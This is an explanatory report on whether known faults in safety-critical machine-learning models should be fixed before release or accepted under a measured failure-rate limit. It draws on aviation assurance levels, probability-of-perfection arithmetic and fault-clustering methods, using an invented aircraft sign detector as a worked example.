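# Fixing or accepting known faults in safety-critical machine-learning models

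## What a known fault in a learned model is, and two ways to judge it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples, rather than a set of rules that a programmer writes. Engineers now build such models into safety-critical systems, such as cars, aircraft and medical equipment, whose malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment. Testing before release often reveals conditions in which a model gives wrong answers. Someone must then decide whether to release the model with those faults or repair it first.

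There are two competing policies for making that decision. The eliminative policy forbids a developer from releasing a model with a known fault that the developer could fix. The quantitative policy allows known faults to remain if the developer has measured how often the model fails and the rate is below a set limit.

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) concludes that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect. An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while critical subsystems in safety engineering must fail less than once in a billion. The two figures measure different things (wrong answers per picture and failures of a whole subsystem), but the National Academies committee still judged the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

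### The sign detector

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analysed a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. This system is the example used throughout. A camera on the aircraft films the way ahead. A neural network, a model made of many layers of simple numerical units, classifies each image by whether it contains such a sign. A fixed rule then combines the results from twelve consecutive images. If six or more are detections, the rule confirms the sign, which leads to an alert in the cockpit.

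The twelve images follow one another so quickly that they all show the same sign in nearly the same light. The system has to work from at most 85 metres away. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's three-second reaction and the braking take up about 66 of those metres, which leaves little more than a second for detection.

Now suppose that the network tends to miss signs in low sun on wet tarmac. This fault is invented, and nothing in Pai's analysis suggests that a real detector has it. Suppose also that 1% of the signs an aircraft meets appear in those conditions, and that the probability of a miss per image is 0.9 there and 0.092 everywhere else. Averaged over all signs, the network misses the sign in about one image in ten, which is the maximum Pai allows.

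### Wrong output, fault and failure

A *wrong output* is a single incorrect answer to a single input, such as when the network reports no sign in an image that contains one. A *fault* is a lasting property of the model that makes it give wrong outputs on a set of inputs that people can describe, here "signs in low sun on wet tarmac". A *failure* is an event in use in which the model's function does not meet a safety requirement, such as when an aircraft rolls towards a no-entry sign and the detector gives no alert.

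Any of these can occur without the next. If the network misses five images out of twelve, it has given five wrong outputs, but the other seven detections still confirm the sign and no failure occurs. With seven misses, the alert stays off. A few scattered misses in clear weather, with no identifiable feature in common, are wrong outputs that do not point to a particular fault. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) similarly cautions that an incorrect classification does not necessarily indicate a bug in the program code, because no learned model can guarantee complete accuracy. Even when all the code is correct, a model can have a fault that came from its training data.

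Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, describes a chain of causes that can end in a safety-related failure. Limits in the training data or the model's design leave the trained model with an insufficiency, which this report calls a fault. When the model receives certain inputs, which Burton calls triggering conditions, the fault causes an erroneous output. The error leads to a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it. A developer can break this chain by repairing the model or by *containment*, which leaves the fault in the model and uses something outside the model to stop it from causing harm.

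Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, noted that standards do not define "error", "fault" and "failure" consistently. In aviation guidance, an "error" is a person's mistake, such as a designer writing a wrong requirement or a mechanic skipping a step. Pai, in a formula, counts every incorrect response from a model as a failure. Before using a failure rate from one document in another, a reader should check what was counted as a failure.

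Two further terms are central to the dispute. A *known fault* is one the developer found and recorded before deciding whether to release the model. A *fixable fault* is a known fault that available methods can remove without unacceptably harming the rest of the model's behaviour. The last condition matters because retraining changes the whole function, so a repair can cause a *regression*, meaning wrong outputs on inputs the model used to handle correctly.

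The National Academies trace such faults to gaps in the training data, labelling mistakes, and accidental correlations. One system for telling bears from dogs, for example, relied on snow in the background. Training also keeps the overall error rate low by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. Faults should therefore be more frequent in unusual conditions, such as low sun on wet tarmac, where test images are also scarce.

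### Why a frozen model can have a failure rate

A model that stops learning before release is a fixed function. Pai points out that the same input therefore always produces the same output, right or wrong. Engineers call errors that repeat in this way *systematic*, in contrast to random hardware failures, where a part that has worked ten thousand times can break on the next use.

The network always gives the same result for the same image. This matters even though no two camera images match exactly, because similar images tend to produce similar results. A miss probability of 0.9 in low sun on wet tarmac means that the network will always miss its target in about nine in ten of the images an aircraft could take in those conditions, and always detect it in the rest.

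The chance lies in which images turn up. Pai expresses this as a sum over all possible inputs x:

P(wrong output) = Σ w(x) · p(x)

Here w(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and p(x) is the probability that x occurs in use. Training fixes w(x), but p(x) depends on where the model is used. A deterministic model can therefore have a failure probability, but only for a stated *operational domain*, which is the set of conditions in which the model is approved to work and how often each occurs. If the aircraft moves to an airport where low sun on wet tarmac affects 5% of signs instead of 1%, the unchanged network misses about 13% of images instead of 10%.

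Khlaaf objects to this kind of reasoning. Software fails because of its design, and Khlaaf argues that measuring its safety as though it failed at random is technically infeasible and does not uncover the design problems responsible. Khlaaf is right that the measurement does not uncover the cause, since a figure of 10% missed images does not show that low sun is to blame. But "infeasible" is too strong for a frozen image classifier, because Pai's sum defines a probability without assuming that anything inside the model is random. In practice, as Burton also stresses, nobody can fully describe how often each input occurs in a setting as varied as road traffic, so any measured rate only approximates the rate in service.

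### Safety objectives and assurance levels

Aviation has the most explicit scale for deciding how low a failure rate must be. The current version for large aeroplanes is in the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A manufacturer first grades how severely the aircraft and the people in or near it would be affected if a function stopped working or worked wrongly. The grade determines the *safety objective*, the highest average probability of the harmful event that the safety assessment allows. This average is the expected number of events during the operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours.

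The grade also determines the *assurance level*, which is how rigorously a component must be developed given the worst effect of its failure. For software, the levels run from A down to E, and the industry guideline DO-178C sets objectives for each, such as reviews, tests and records that trace each requirement to the code. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the number of objectives for levels A to D.

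| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10,000,000 | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
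| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E | none |

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, reconstructs the rough arithmetic behind the figure of one in a billion. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, it has a hundred such conditions in total. For none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each must be held to about one in a billion per hour. Modern fleets are larger and fly more, but the number remains as a convention.

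The FAA also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. For minor effects, it asks for no calculation and accepts common industry practice as sufficient.

The sign detector belongs at that lower end. Pilots remain responsible for seeing the signs, and the alert is extra protection for a distracted crew, so its loss or malfunction counts as minor. The objective of one in a thousand per flight hour covers the whole alert. Pai takes from this objective a budget for the part with the neural network, whose probability of failing to confirm a sign must stay below 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation.

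Ordinary software gets no such budget. Pai explains that the software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes. Software therefore gets an assurance level but no failure rate. Hardware gets both an assurance level, for how rigorously it was designed, and a failure rate, for how likely it is to break. Pai expects regulators to require both for machine-learning components too.

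Rushby finds it puzzling that the table ties each severity to a tolerable rate of failure, while the objectives for software all concern correctness, and level A merely has more of them than level D. One proposed answer uses the *probability of perfection*, the probability that a program contains no fault of the kind in question. This suits software that is supposed to be free of such faults by the time it is approved. Rushby and colleagues write that if reviewers did find faults at that stage, this would cast serious doubt on the development process. The developer of a learned model cannot draw the same conclusion from a fault, because some wrong outputs are certain even when the process has gone well.

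### The two policies in their strict forms

Burton's notation helps to state the policies exactly. Let A(i) mean that input i meets the assumptions about the operating conditions, and let G(i) mean that the output for that input meets the safety guarantees. The most demanding standard would be:

for every input i, if A(i) then G(i)

Burton grants that nobody can prove this for all possible inputs of a realistic system. The eliminative policy still allows no exceptions, but it applies to known faults rather than to all possible inputs. In its strict form, **a developer may not release a model while it contains a known fixable fault**. The developer must record each known fault, describe the inputs it affects, and provide evidence either that a repair has worked or that no available repair would work without unacceptable harm elsewhere. The developer need not show how often any of these inputs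 occurs.

The quantitative policy rests on Burton's second condition:

P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the model meets its guarantees. In its strict form, the criterion **allows known faults to remain if the measured failure rate stays below a set limit**. The rate that remains at release, per use or per hour, is the *residual failure rate*. The developer must produce a description of the operational domain that includes how often its conditions occur, a limit derived from the safety objective, and test results from inputs that match the domain. Burton points out that a lower limit requires a more exact estimate. A list of faults may help the developer choose tests, but the decision to accept the model does not depend on it.

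Each policy extends an older engineering practice. The eliminative policy follows the way engineers treat software, where a systematic failure has a definite cause and only a change to the design or its documentation removes it. The quantitative policy follows the way they treat hardware, and it fits the National Academies' definition of safety as risk below a level that society tolerates. A learned model fits neither practice well, because it repeats its mistakes as software does but is expected to fail sometimes, as hardware is.

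Both policies permit odd results if taken literally. The eliminative policy doesn't cap the harm from a fault that nobody can fix, so a model with a severe unfixable fault could pass. The quantitative policy would let a developer leave in a fault that a day of retraining would remove, as long as the total stayed under the limit. The National Academies recommend that machine-learning components maintain verified levels of accuracy throughout their operational domain, which is stricter than requiring an average. The sign detector misses one image in ten on average but nine in ten in one part of its domain, so it would not meet this standard.

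A reviewer applying the eliminative policy to this detector would ask whether more training images of low sun on wet tarmac would fix the fault without making the network perform worse elsewhere. If so, the detector could not ship, even though the fault affects one sign in a hundred. A reviewer applying the quantitative policy would ask whether unconfirmed signs, including those in low sun, stay below 2 per 10,000 taxi operations.

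## What each policy can and cannot prove

The dispute between the two policies is older than machine learning. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two extreme positions in a debate about ordinary critical software. Engineers who take the "statistical" position run a program under conditions that reproduce its real use, record its failures and infer a failure rate. Those who take the "perfectionist" position look for evidence that the program contains no faults. They rely on careful development, document reviews, systematic testing and formal proof (a mathematical demonstration that code satisfies a written specification).

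The quantitative policy depends on statistical arguments. The eliminative policy developed from perfectionist arguments but is less strict, because it covers only known faults.

Bertolino and Strigini thought that industry and its standards were mostly perfectionist, though often implicitly. In their experience, the people who approved life-critical software saw an extra verification step as a way to raise the chance that the software had no dangerous defects, rather than as a way to lower its failure rate. This made the two kinds of evidence hard to compare, so Bertolino and Strigini wrote a formula that contains both.

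### The survival formula

The formula relates three quantities:

- P_perf is the probability of perfection.
- θ is the probability that the program, if it is faulty, fails in a single use.
- P_surv(T) is the probability that the program gets through T uses without failing.

A "use" here means a large unit, such as a whole flight or one emergency in which a shutdown system must act. Failures within a flight often cluster, but analysts can usually treat separate flights as statistically independent.

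Development produces either a perfect program or a faulty one. A perfect program survives any number of uses. A faulty program may also survive T uses, if none of them happens to trigger a fault. These two cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up:

P_surv(T) = P_perf + P(program is faulty and does not fail in T uses)

The program is faulty with probability 1 − P_perf. A faulty program gets through one use with probability 1 − θ, and through T independent uses with probability (1 − θ)^T. Therefore:

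P_surv(T) = P_perf + (1 − P_perf) · (1 − θ)^T

The first term does not depend on T, while the second shrinks towards zero as T, the number of uses, grows. The chance of survival therefore never falls below the probability of perfection, P_perf, however long the program runs. Someone who argues only from statistics sets P_perf to zero and is left with (1 − θ)^T. This is cautious, because any real chance of perfection would raise the predicted chance of survival.

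### Three lengths of service

Bertolino and Strigini applied the purely statistical version to three systems. A protection system in a nuclear power plant faces two demands a year for 30 years. An airliner type has 400 aircraft that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years. A car model sells a million cars that each make 300 trips a year for ten years. The last column below, calculated from the same formula, gives the failure rate at which each system would have a 90% chance of never failing.

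| System | Uses in service life | Chance of no failure at θ = 1 in 1,000 | at 1 in 10 million | at 1 in a billion | θ that gives a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection system | 60 | 94% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 1 in 570 |
| Airliner type | 3.6 million | about 0 | 70% | 99.6% | 1 in 34 million |
| Car model | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 5% | 1 in 28 billion |

At a failure rate of one in ten million flights, the chance that the airliner type completes 3.6 million flights without a failure is (1 − 0.0000001)^3,600,000, or about 70%. That leaves a 30% chance of at least one failure. Aviation rules require that no catastrophic failure be expected during the whole life of an aircraft type. If that means a probability below 10%, as Bertolino and Strigini suggest, then a rate of one in ten million is too high. Testing before release could hardly demonstrate even that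 rate.

A 90% probability of perfection would be enough, because it guarantees at least a 90% chance of survival whether the system is used 60 times, 3.6 million times or 3 billion times. This advantage hardly matters for the nuclear system, because a modest failure rate gives the same assurance.

The weakness of this floor is that a 99% probability that a program is perfect gives no information about how often it would fail if it is not. Bertolino and Strigini cite two systems that engineers had developed for very high reliability. The first delivered version of the Space Shuttle's software had a bug that caused a synchronisation error in more than one start-up in a hundred. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. A single realistic test can detect a fault like Ariane 5's, so even a convinced perfectionist has reason to run some realistic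 tests.

### Where a probability of perfection comes from

Critics object that nobody can show with certainty that a program is perfect. Programs often turn out to contain bugs after rigorous checking, and a correct proof covers an abstract description of a program, not the physical computer that runs it. Bertolino and Strigini accept this but reply that their argument requires only a probability that the program is perfect. An assessor could estimate this by counting how many similar programs from the same company turned out to have no defects. But they found that hardly anyone collected such figures, and they thought it very difficult to justify even moderate confidence that a program is perfect unless it is extremely simple.

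*On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) distinguishes two meanings of "probability of perfection". It can mean the share of perfect programs among all those a given development process could produce, or an assessor's confidence that one particular program is perfect. Figures for past programs can inform that confidence only if the new program resembles them. Even a formal proof does not guarantee perfection, because the proving tool may contain faults and the specification may misstate the real problem.

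Assessors have also tried to infer a failure rate directly from evidence about the development process, arguing that a team that followed the methods for a given level must have achieved the corresponding rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, find no scientific basis for this inference. Even an exact count of the remaining faults would not give a rate, because one fault may cause a failure on every use and another once in a million years. They propose that process evidence should support only a probability of perfection, and that information about the failure rate should come from testing or operation.

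Combining the two normally requires a full prior distribution, which gives the probability the assessor assigned to each possible failure rate before the tests. Few people could justify one, so Strigini and Povyakalo calculate the worst case. They prove that the most pessimistic prior assigns all the probability that the program is faulty to a single failure rate q. The worst value of q is intermediate, because the tests would already have exposed a very high failure rate and a very low one would do little harm later.

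Suppose that a program has completed n uses without failure, and let x = (1 − q)^n be the chance that a faulty version would have done so. The probability of surviving another n uses is then:

(P_perf + (1 − P_perf) · x²) / (P_perf + (1 − P_perf) · x)

With P_perf at 0.5, the minimum value of this expression for any q is about 83%. With P_perf at 0.9, the minimum is 97%. A car fleet that has operated for a year without a failure would therefore have a good chance of completing a second year, with the same amount of driving, without one. Over longer periods, the minimum falls towards P_perf.

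Rushby and colleagues use this result to explain how aircraft certification could work. Flight tests might supply only about a thousand flights, whereas the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. The tests cannot support a prediction for an aircraft type's whole life, but they can support one for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Six months without failure then support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six, and so on. To check the explanation numerically, the team proposed asking certifiers to estimate how many of 100 systems that had met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of the flaws those objectives target. Because this experiment was only planned, the explanation still lacked measured values for its most important quantity.

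Testing alone does little to raise confidence that a program is perfect. In one of Zhao's examples, an assessor begins with 90% confidence in perfection and gives a 5% probability to a failure rate above one in a thousand. After 100,000 tests without failure, the guaranteed confidence in perfection is only 94.7%, because the tests rule out the 5% of bad cases and leave 0.90 out of 0.95. Even an infinite number of tests would not raise this figure further, since testing cannot distinguish a perfect program from one whose faults almost never show.

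Zhao's remedy is to aim for "quasi-perfection", a failure rate so low that the program would probably never fail in service. If the threshold is one failure in ten million, the same assessor can be more than 99.999% confident that the program's failure rate is below it after 100 million tests without failure.

### What a known fault does to the argument

Now suppose that the developer has found a fault that can cause failures, and has left it in. The program is certainly faulty, so P_perf is zero and the formula reduces to:

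P_surv(T) = (1 − θ)^T

Once a component has a known fault, the probability that it is fault-free no longer sets a minimum on its chance of never failing. The safety argument must then rest on the failure rate alone. Suppose the evidence had supported a 90% probability that a component of the airliner type was free of faults. If the newly discovered fault causes a failure in one flight in ten million, the chance that the type completes its service life without a failure drops from at least 90% to at most 70%.

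No later run of successful tests can restore the floor. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*, show why, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A perfect program passes every test, so after n passes:

P(perfect, given n passes) = P_perf / P(n passes)

If P_perf is zero, the result is zero for every n. Quasi-perfection does not avoid this problem. A program with a very rare known fault could be quasi-perfect, but in Zhao's calculation, successful tests do little to raise the guaranteed result unless there is some initial confidence in outright perfection.

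A single failure in service, if a design fault caused it, undermines the perfectionist argument just as a fault found in the laboratory does. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this fragility an advantage because it matches how engineers behave. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers may withdraw and repair it, which creates a new product with its own probability of perfection. They may instead show that the design was not to blame, or that the fault is real but causes failures rarely enough to be acceptable. The first response follows the eliminative policy, and the last follows the quantitative one.

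A developer who chooses the last response can still make some use of the earlier evidence. Let p be the probability that the program has no *other* faults, and let θ_k be the rate at which the known fault causes failures. The survival formula then extends to:

P_surv(T) ≥ p · (1 − θ_k)^T

If p is 0.9 and θ_k is one in 100 million, the airliner type has at least an 87% chance of a service life without failure, only slightly less than before. The car model makes 3 billion trips, so the same fault would cause about 30 failures, and the guaranteed chance of avoiding failure is practically zero. Whether a rare known fault makes the prediction useless therefore depends on the size of the fleet and on whether the developer can show that θ_k is that low.

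### Perfection against a named class of failures

A program with a known fault can still be called perfect in a limited sense, because Bertolino and Strigini point out that all their terms can refer to dangerous failures alone. For example, a program that sometimes displays the wrong date may still be perfect with respect to failures that could injure someone. They consider a probability of perfection above 90% plausible in two situations. In the first, the program is very simple and engineers have checked it intensively, as with a few lines of code that compare a sensor reading with a threshold. In the second, the claim covers only certain failures, such as deadlock (parts of a program waiting for one another forever), and a proof or rigorous checks exclude them.

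The sign detector's fixed rule is a simple component. It has twelve yes-or-no inputs, so a developer can test all 4,096 (2^12) combinations. The developer could then claim, with high probability, that the rule never confirms a sign on five detections and never fails to confirm one on six. This claim holds despite the network's trouble with low sun on wet tarmac, but it offers no protection against that trouble, because the rule is working correctly when eleven of its inputs are misses and it does not confirm a sign.

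*Safe AI* (2022) divides autonomous systems in the same way. It assumes that everything except the perception unit is "possibly perfect" and that only a faulty perception unit can cause a failure.

No one can claim that the perception unit is perfect for its whole task. In Pai's sum over all inputs, the probability of a wrong output is above zero if the model gives a wrong answer to even one input that can occur in use. Testers who measure a miss rate of one image in ten have already seen many wrong answers. The detector as a whole tolerates six misses out of twelve images, so it could in principle be perfect even though its network is not. That would require that no approach to any sign in the operational domain ever produces seven misses, but misses are likely to occur together because the twelve images are nearly alike.

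Developers cannot prove that the network always recognises a sign. The proof would need a specification that gives the right answer for every possible array of pixels. Nobody can write one, which is why developers train a network instead.

In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) set different goals for a simple nuclear protection system and a self-driving car. They let the assessor be 70% confident that the nuclear system's software has no faults. They consider fault-free software unrealistic for the car because it relies on machine learning for a complex task. Their example assumes the car's probability of a fatal event per mile can never be below one in 10^15, and the developers aim for one in 10^10.

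This weakens the case for the eliminative policy. Removing the only known fault from a simple program can raise the probability of perfection from zero to a useful value. But if a developer retrains the sign detector on images of low sun, other wrong outputs remain, so the probability of perfection for the whole task stays at zero. The retraining can still be worthwhile, but only because it lowers the failure rate, which is what the quantitative policy measures.

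An imperfect detector can still be usable. At Pai's limit of 2 unconfirmed signs per 10,000 taxi operations, the chance of completing 10,000 operations without one is only about 14%. Regulators can accept that because a failure has only a minor effect. If a failure could destroy the aircraft, the same probability would be a strong reason not to let the model act alone.

### When the tests may not match real use

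When a model cannot be perfect, the argument depends entirely on the measured rate, which is only as reliable as the match between the test inputs and the operational domain. Bertolino and Strigini regarded this as the main problem with the statistical position. Perfectionists have a good answer for software that might be perfect, because if it handles every possible input correctly, the frequency of each input does not matter. Testers can then choose inputs likely to expose faults and need not imitate real use. The developer of a perception model cannot give this answer, because the model will not handle every input correctly.

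Salako and Zhao examined how an assessor's confidence changes when the test results might not be independent. In their first example, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants assurance that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000. If the results are independent, every success adds confidence. If the assessor allows for the possibility that one success makes the next more likely, confidence rises at first but eventually falls as the successes continue, because a long run without failures may mean that the tests were too easy or that the testers missed some failures.

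Confidence does not collapse in this way if the software might be perfect, because perfection remains a good explanation for a failure-free record. A learned model lacks that protection, but a few isolated failures can raise confidence in it, because they are evidence against the results being linked. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a system with some failures earns more confidence than one with none.

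*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) deals with known changes in conditions, such as when a vehicle that collected its evidence in autumn and winter will now drive the same roads in spring and summer. The assessor must state how confident they are that the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old, and can support that confidence by comparing how often each kind of traffic scenario occurs in both. A list of known faults would help with the comparison. If the sign detector is known to fail in low sun on wet tarmac, and it moves to an airport where that is five times as common, the assessor already knows that the assumption of no added danger is doubtful.

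Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, start from an assessor's confidence that a classifier meets an accuracy target rather than that it is perfect, so one failure no longer reduces that confidence to zero. If the target is 99.99% correct answers and a failure follows a very long faultless run, the classifier needs about 9,999 more correct classifications to restore the earlier confidence.

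They also warn against logs that record when a classifier failed but not how. An assessor who does not know whether a failure was a missed hazard or a false alarm can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. For the sign detector, the log would have to separate missed signs from false alerts and include the misses that no pilot noticed.

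## Deciding which wrong outputs are fixable faults

The eliminative policy applies to faults, but a test run produces only a list of wrong outputs. The developer of the sign detector might have 200 images in which the network apparently missed a sign, with no indication of how many faults caused them. To identify the faults, the developer checks whether each label is correct and whether the image holds enough information for anyone to answer, then groups the remaining cases by shared cause and records each group as a condition in the operational domain.

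### Checking the label and the image

A test counts an output as wrong when it differs from the label a person gave the image, but sometimes the label is wrong. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large classifier made on a part of ImageNet. Five reviewers examined every prediction that earlier reviewers had not assessed, discussed their disagreements and voted, then went through the remaining cases again. The classifier had answered "taxi" for one car whose only obvious taxi marking was its yellow colour. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and found that its taxis looked exactly like the car.

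Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 298 turned out to be correct, unclear or wrongly labelled. The other 378 were real mistakes, and the classifier's measured accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

Labels can also hide errors. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) describes relabelling 97 images from KITTI, a widely used set of driving scenes. The number of labelled objects rose from 566 to 955, and nearly all the additions were cars that were partly hidden, far away or cut off by the edge of the picture. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that corrected labels for four datasets, including KITTI, reduced the rate of missing objects by 50% to 72%.

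If a detector overlooks a car that nobody labelled, the test records no error. A developer who rechecks only the apparent mistakes will never find these misses, so rechecking can only lower the error count. The developer should therefore also check a sample of images that the detector apparently got right.

Some images don't contain enough information to determine the correct output. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), people who judged a classifier's apparent mistakes found a noticeable number "undecidable". In a safety-critical system, the requirement must specify what the model should be able to detect. Burton notes that "detect a pedestrian" is too vague unless it specifies the distance and how much of the person may be hidden.

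If fog completely hides a no-entry sign, retraining the network cannot recover the missing information. The developer could add another sensor or exclude dense fog from the operational domain. Until then, the pilot gets no alert, so the miss still counts towards the failure rate.

### What causes a group of wrong outputs

The cause of a fault largely determines whether the developer can fix it. In Burton's analysis of a pedestrian detector, the remedy for gaps and accidental correlations in the training data is better data. If a tiny change to an image changes a network's output, developers can train the network on deliberately altered images.

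Other causes are harder to remove. For example, the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the task, or the world may change after training. Burton lists no remedy for such changes during design and relies on detecting unfamiliar inputs in operation.

Wrong outputs that look alike can have different causes. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020) examined a network that classifies where a driver is looking. In some groups of errors, the pupil was barely visible. In another, the eye looked straight ahead. The network had no class for that direction, so it labelled some of these images "top centre" and others "top left". It also labelled a different group "top centre", but for another reason. Engineers would have to add a "straight ahead" class, because more images of eyes looking straight ahead would not help without one.

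### Grouping wrong outputs automatically

Nobody can easily spot what hundreds of images have in common, so researchers use clustering, in which a program groups similar items without knowing the groups in advance. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, compared 99 ways of doing this. The version they recommend has three steps:

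1. A network already trained on ImageNet converts each wrongly handled image into a long list of numbers that describe its visual features.
2. A second program compresses these lists while keeping similar images close together.
3. A third program forms clusters where many images lie close together, and leaves isolated images out.

An engineer then looks at each cluster and names what its images share. In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022), participants tried this with 5, 10 or 15 images from a cluster. According to Attaoui and colleagues, five were enough.

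To measure how well the clusters matched real causes, the team created errors with known causes. They took images that six automotive networks had handled correctly and altered them until the networks failed, for example by darkening them or drawing a mask over a driver's face. With the recommended method, on average 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared one cause. The team counted a cause as revealed if it accounted for at least 90% of the images in some cluster, and 96.7% of the causes met that threshold.

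The method also did well on errors the networks already made, though the team could test this on only three networks and used a looser definition of success.

No method did well at finding causes that accounted for less than 5% of the wrong outputs. In a test that mirrored real use, low sun on wet tarmac would account for about 9% of the sign detector's misses, so clustering would probably reveal it. If those conditions were half as common, the share would fall just below 5% and the fault could easily go unnoticed.

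Similarity between inputs in a cluster does not prove that they share a fault. To test whether they do, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, retrained models on 85% of one cluster and measured accuracy on the remaining 15% and on other clusters. The tests covered handwritten digits, steering angles, Android apps and film reviews. Accuracy rose by an average of 67 to 87 percentage points on the remaining 15%, but by only 16 to 32 points on the other clusters.

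Zhang and colleagues conclude that each cluster represents a separate fault. The gains on other clusters suggest that the separation is incomplete. They also tested only inputs the models had got wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether the retraining caused regressions.

### Describing and recording the fault

A cluster of errors becomes a known fault once someone can say which inputs it covers. *CB-SLICE* (2026) criticises earlier methods that found clusters without explaining them. It also warns that a separate language model may describe a cluster inaccurately, because it has no access to how the tested model reached its answers. *CB-SLICE* ties each cluster to concepts that the tested model uses, so it only works on models built around such concepts.

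In *GH-ESD*, a study from Apple (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model first proposes conditions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model scores how well each object fits the condition, and a statistical test checks whether errors become more common as the fit improves. The test rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. There were too few examples of cars heavily hidden by trees to decide, so a real fault of that kind would have stayed off the list of faults.

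A useful record for the sign detector would include a written description of the condition, the numbers of images tested and missed, the suspected cause, and the result of any attempted repair. It should also include the error's possible consequences. Attaoui and colleagues give the example of a car that checks for unattended children. Objects left in child seats might often confuse its network, but these errors would cause false alarms rather than danger.

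### Searching for faults that the test images do not show

Clustering can only group errors that a test has already produced. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) adapts a method that software testers use to look for expected kinds of mistake, such as division by zero. Testers first choose a class of defect, such as poor performance in weather missing from the test data. They then measure how well the existing tests cover it and add images where coverage is too low. If the model performs worse on the new images, they have found a weakness and keep the images. They then repeat the process for another class.

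Sahu and Carlan tried this on a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of the signs in the original test images, but 32.6% after they added artificial snow. They also tested a network that marks railway tracks in images, scoring it by how closely the marked area overlapped the correct one. The score fell from 57.68% to 43.87% when they added artificial fog.

The researchers listed what an image might contain, such as a road, a fence or a person, and 712 of the 714 possible pairs appeared in the railway test set. But the list did not include weather, and none of the images showed fog. A high coverage figure therefore does not show that a test set includes conditions missing from the list. Tests with artificial weather can also mislead, because the network may be reacting to the way the snow was drawn, so testers should confirm the fault with real images.

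### Exact counterexamples and statistical patterns

In a review of 217 papers, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, separate testing from *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof. One property that engineers try to prove is that small changes to an image x do not alter the network's answer:

for every image x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, answer(x′) = answer(x)

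Here ε is the largest change considered. A successful verification run either proves the statement or refutes it by finding a counterexample, an image x′ for which the statement is false.

A cluster of misses supports a different kind of claim, that the network usually fails under certain conditions. Suppose the sign detector misses the sign in 36 of 40 test images taken in low sun on wet tarmac. It still detects the sign in the other four, and another 40 images might produce 34 misses or 38. The strength of the claim depends on how many images were tested and how they were chosen.

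The eliminative policy fits the cluster better than the counterexample, even though the counterexample is more certain, because pilots will meet the condition the cluster describes, while x′ may be an arrangement of pixels that no camera will ever record. On its own, x′ shows only one wrong output, but it becomes evidence of a fault if the developer finds that the model also gets similar images wrong, for instance whenever they are slightly overexposed.

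Sahu and Carlan note that formal verification works only for networks of a few thousand neurons, while those in safety-critical systems usually have millions. Most known faults will therefore be found through testing.

### Sorting 200 missed signs

The following invented example applies the whole procedure to the sign detector. The testers included many images from rare conditions, so the numbers do not show how often each problem would occur in service.

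| Group | Misses | What the reviewers find | Does the eliminative policy require a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 22 | The image shows a different sign, and the network was right | No |
| Unreadable | 28 | A vehicle or glare hides the sign completely | No |
| Low sun on wet tarmac | 36 | The training data contained few such images, and a trial retraining cures the problem without harm elsewhere | Yes |
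| Sign half covered by snow | 24 | Every attempted retraining makes the network mistake other round signs for no-entry signs | No |
| Distant sign | 30 | The network shrinks each image, which leaves the sign only a few pixels wide | Only if a redesign counts as available |
| Scattered | 60 | The images have no identifiable condition in common | No |

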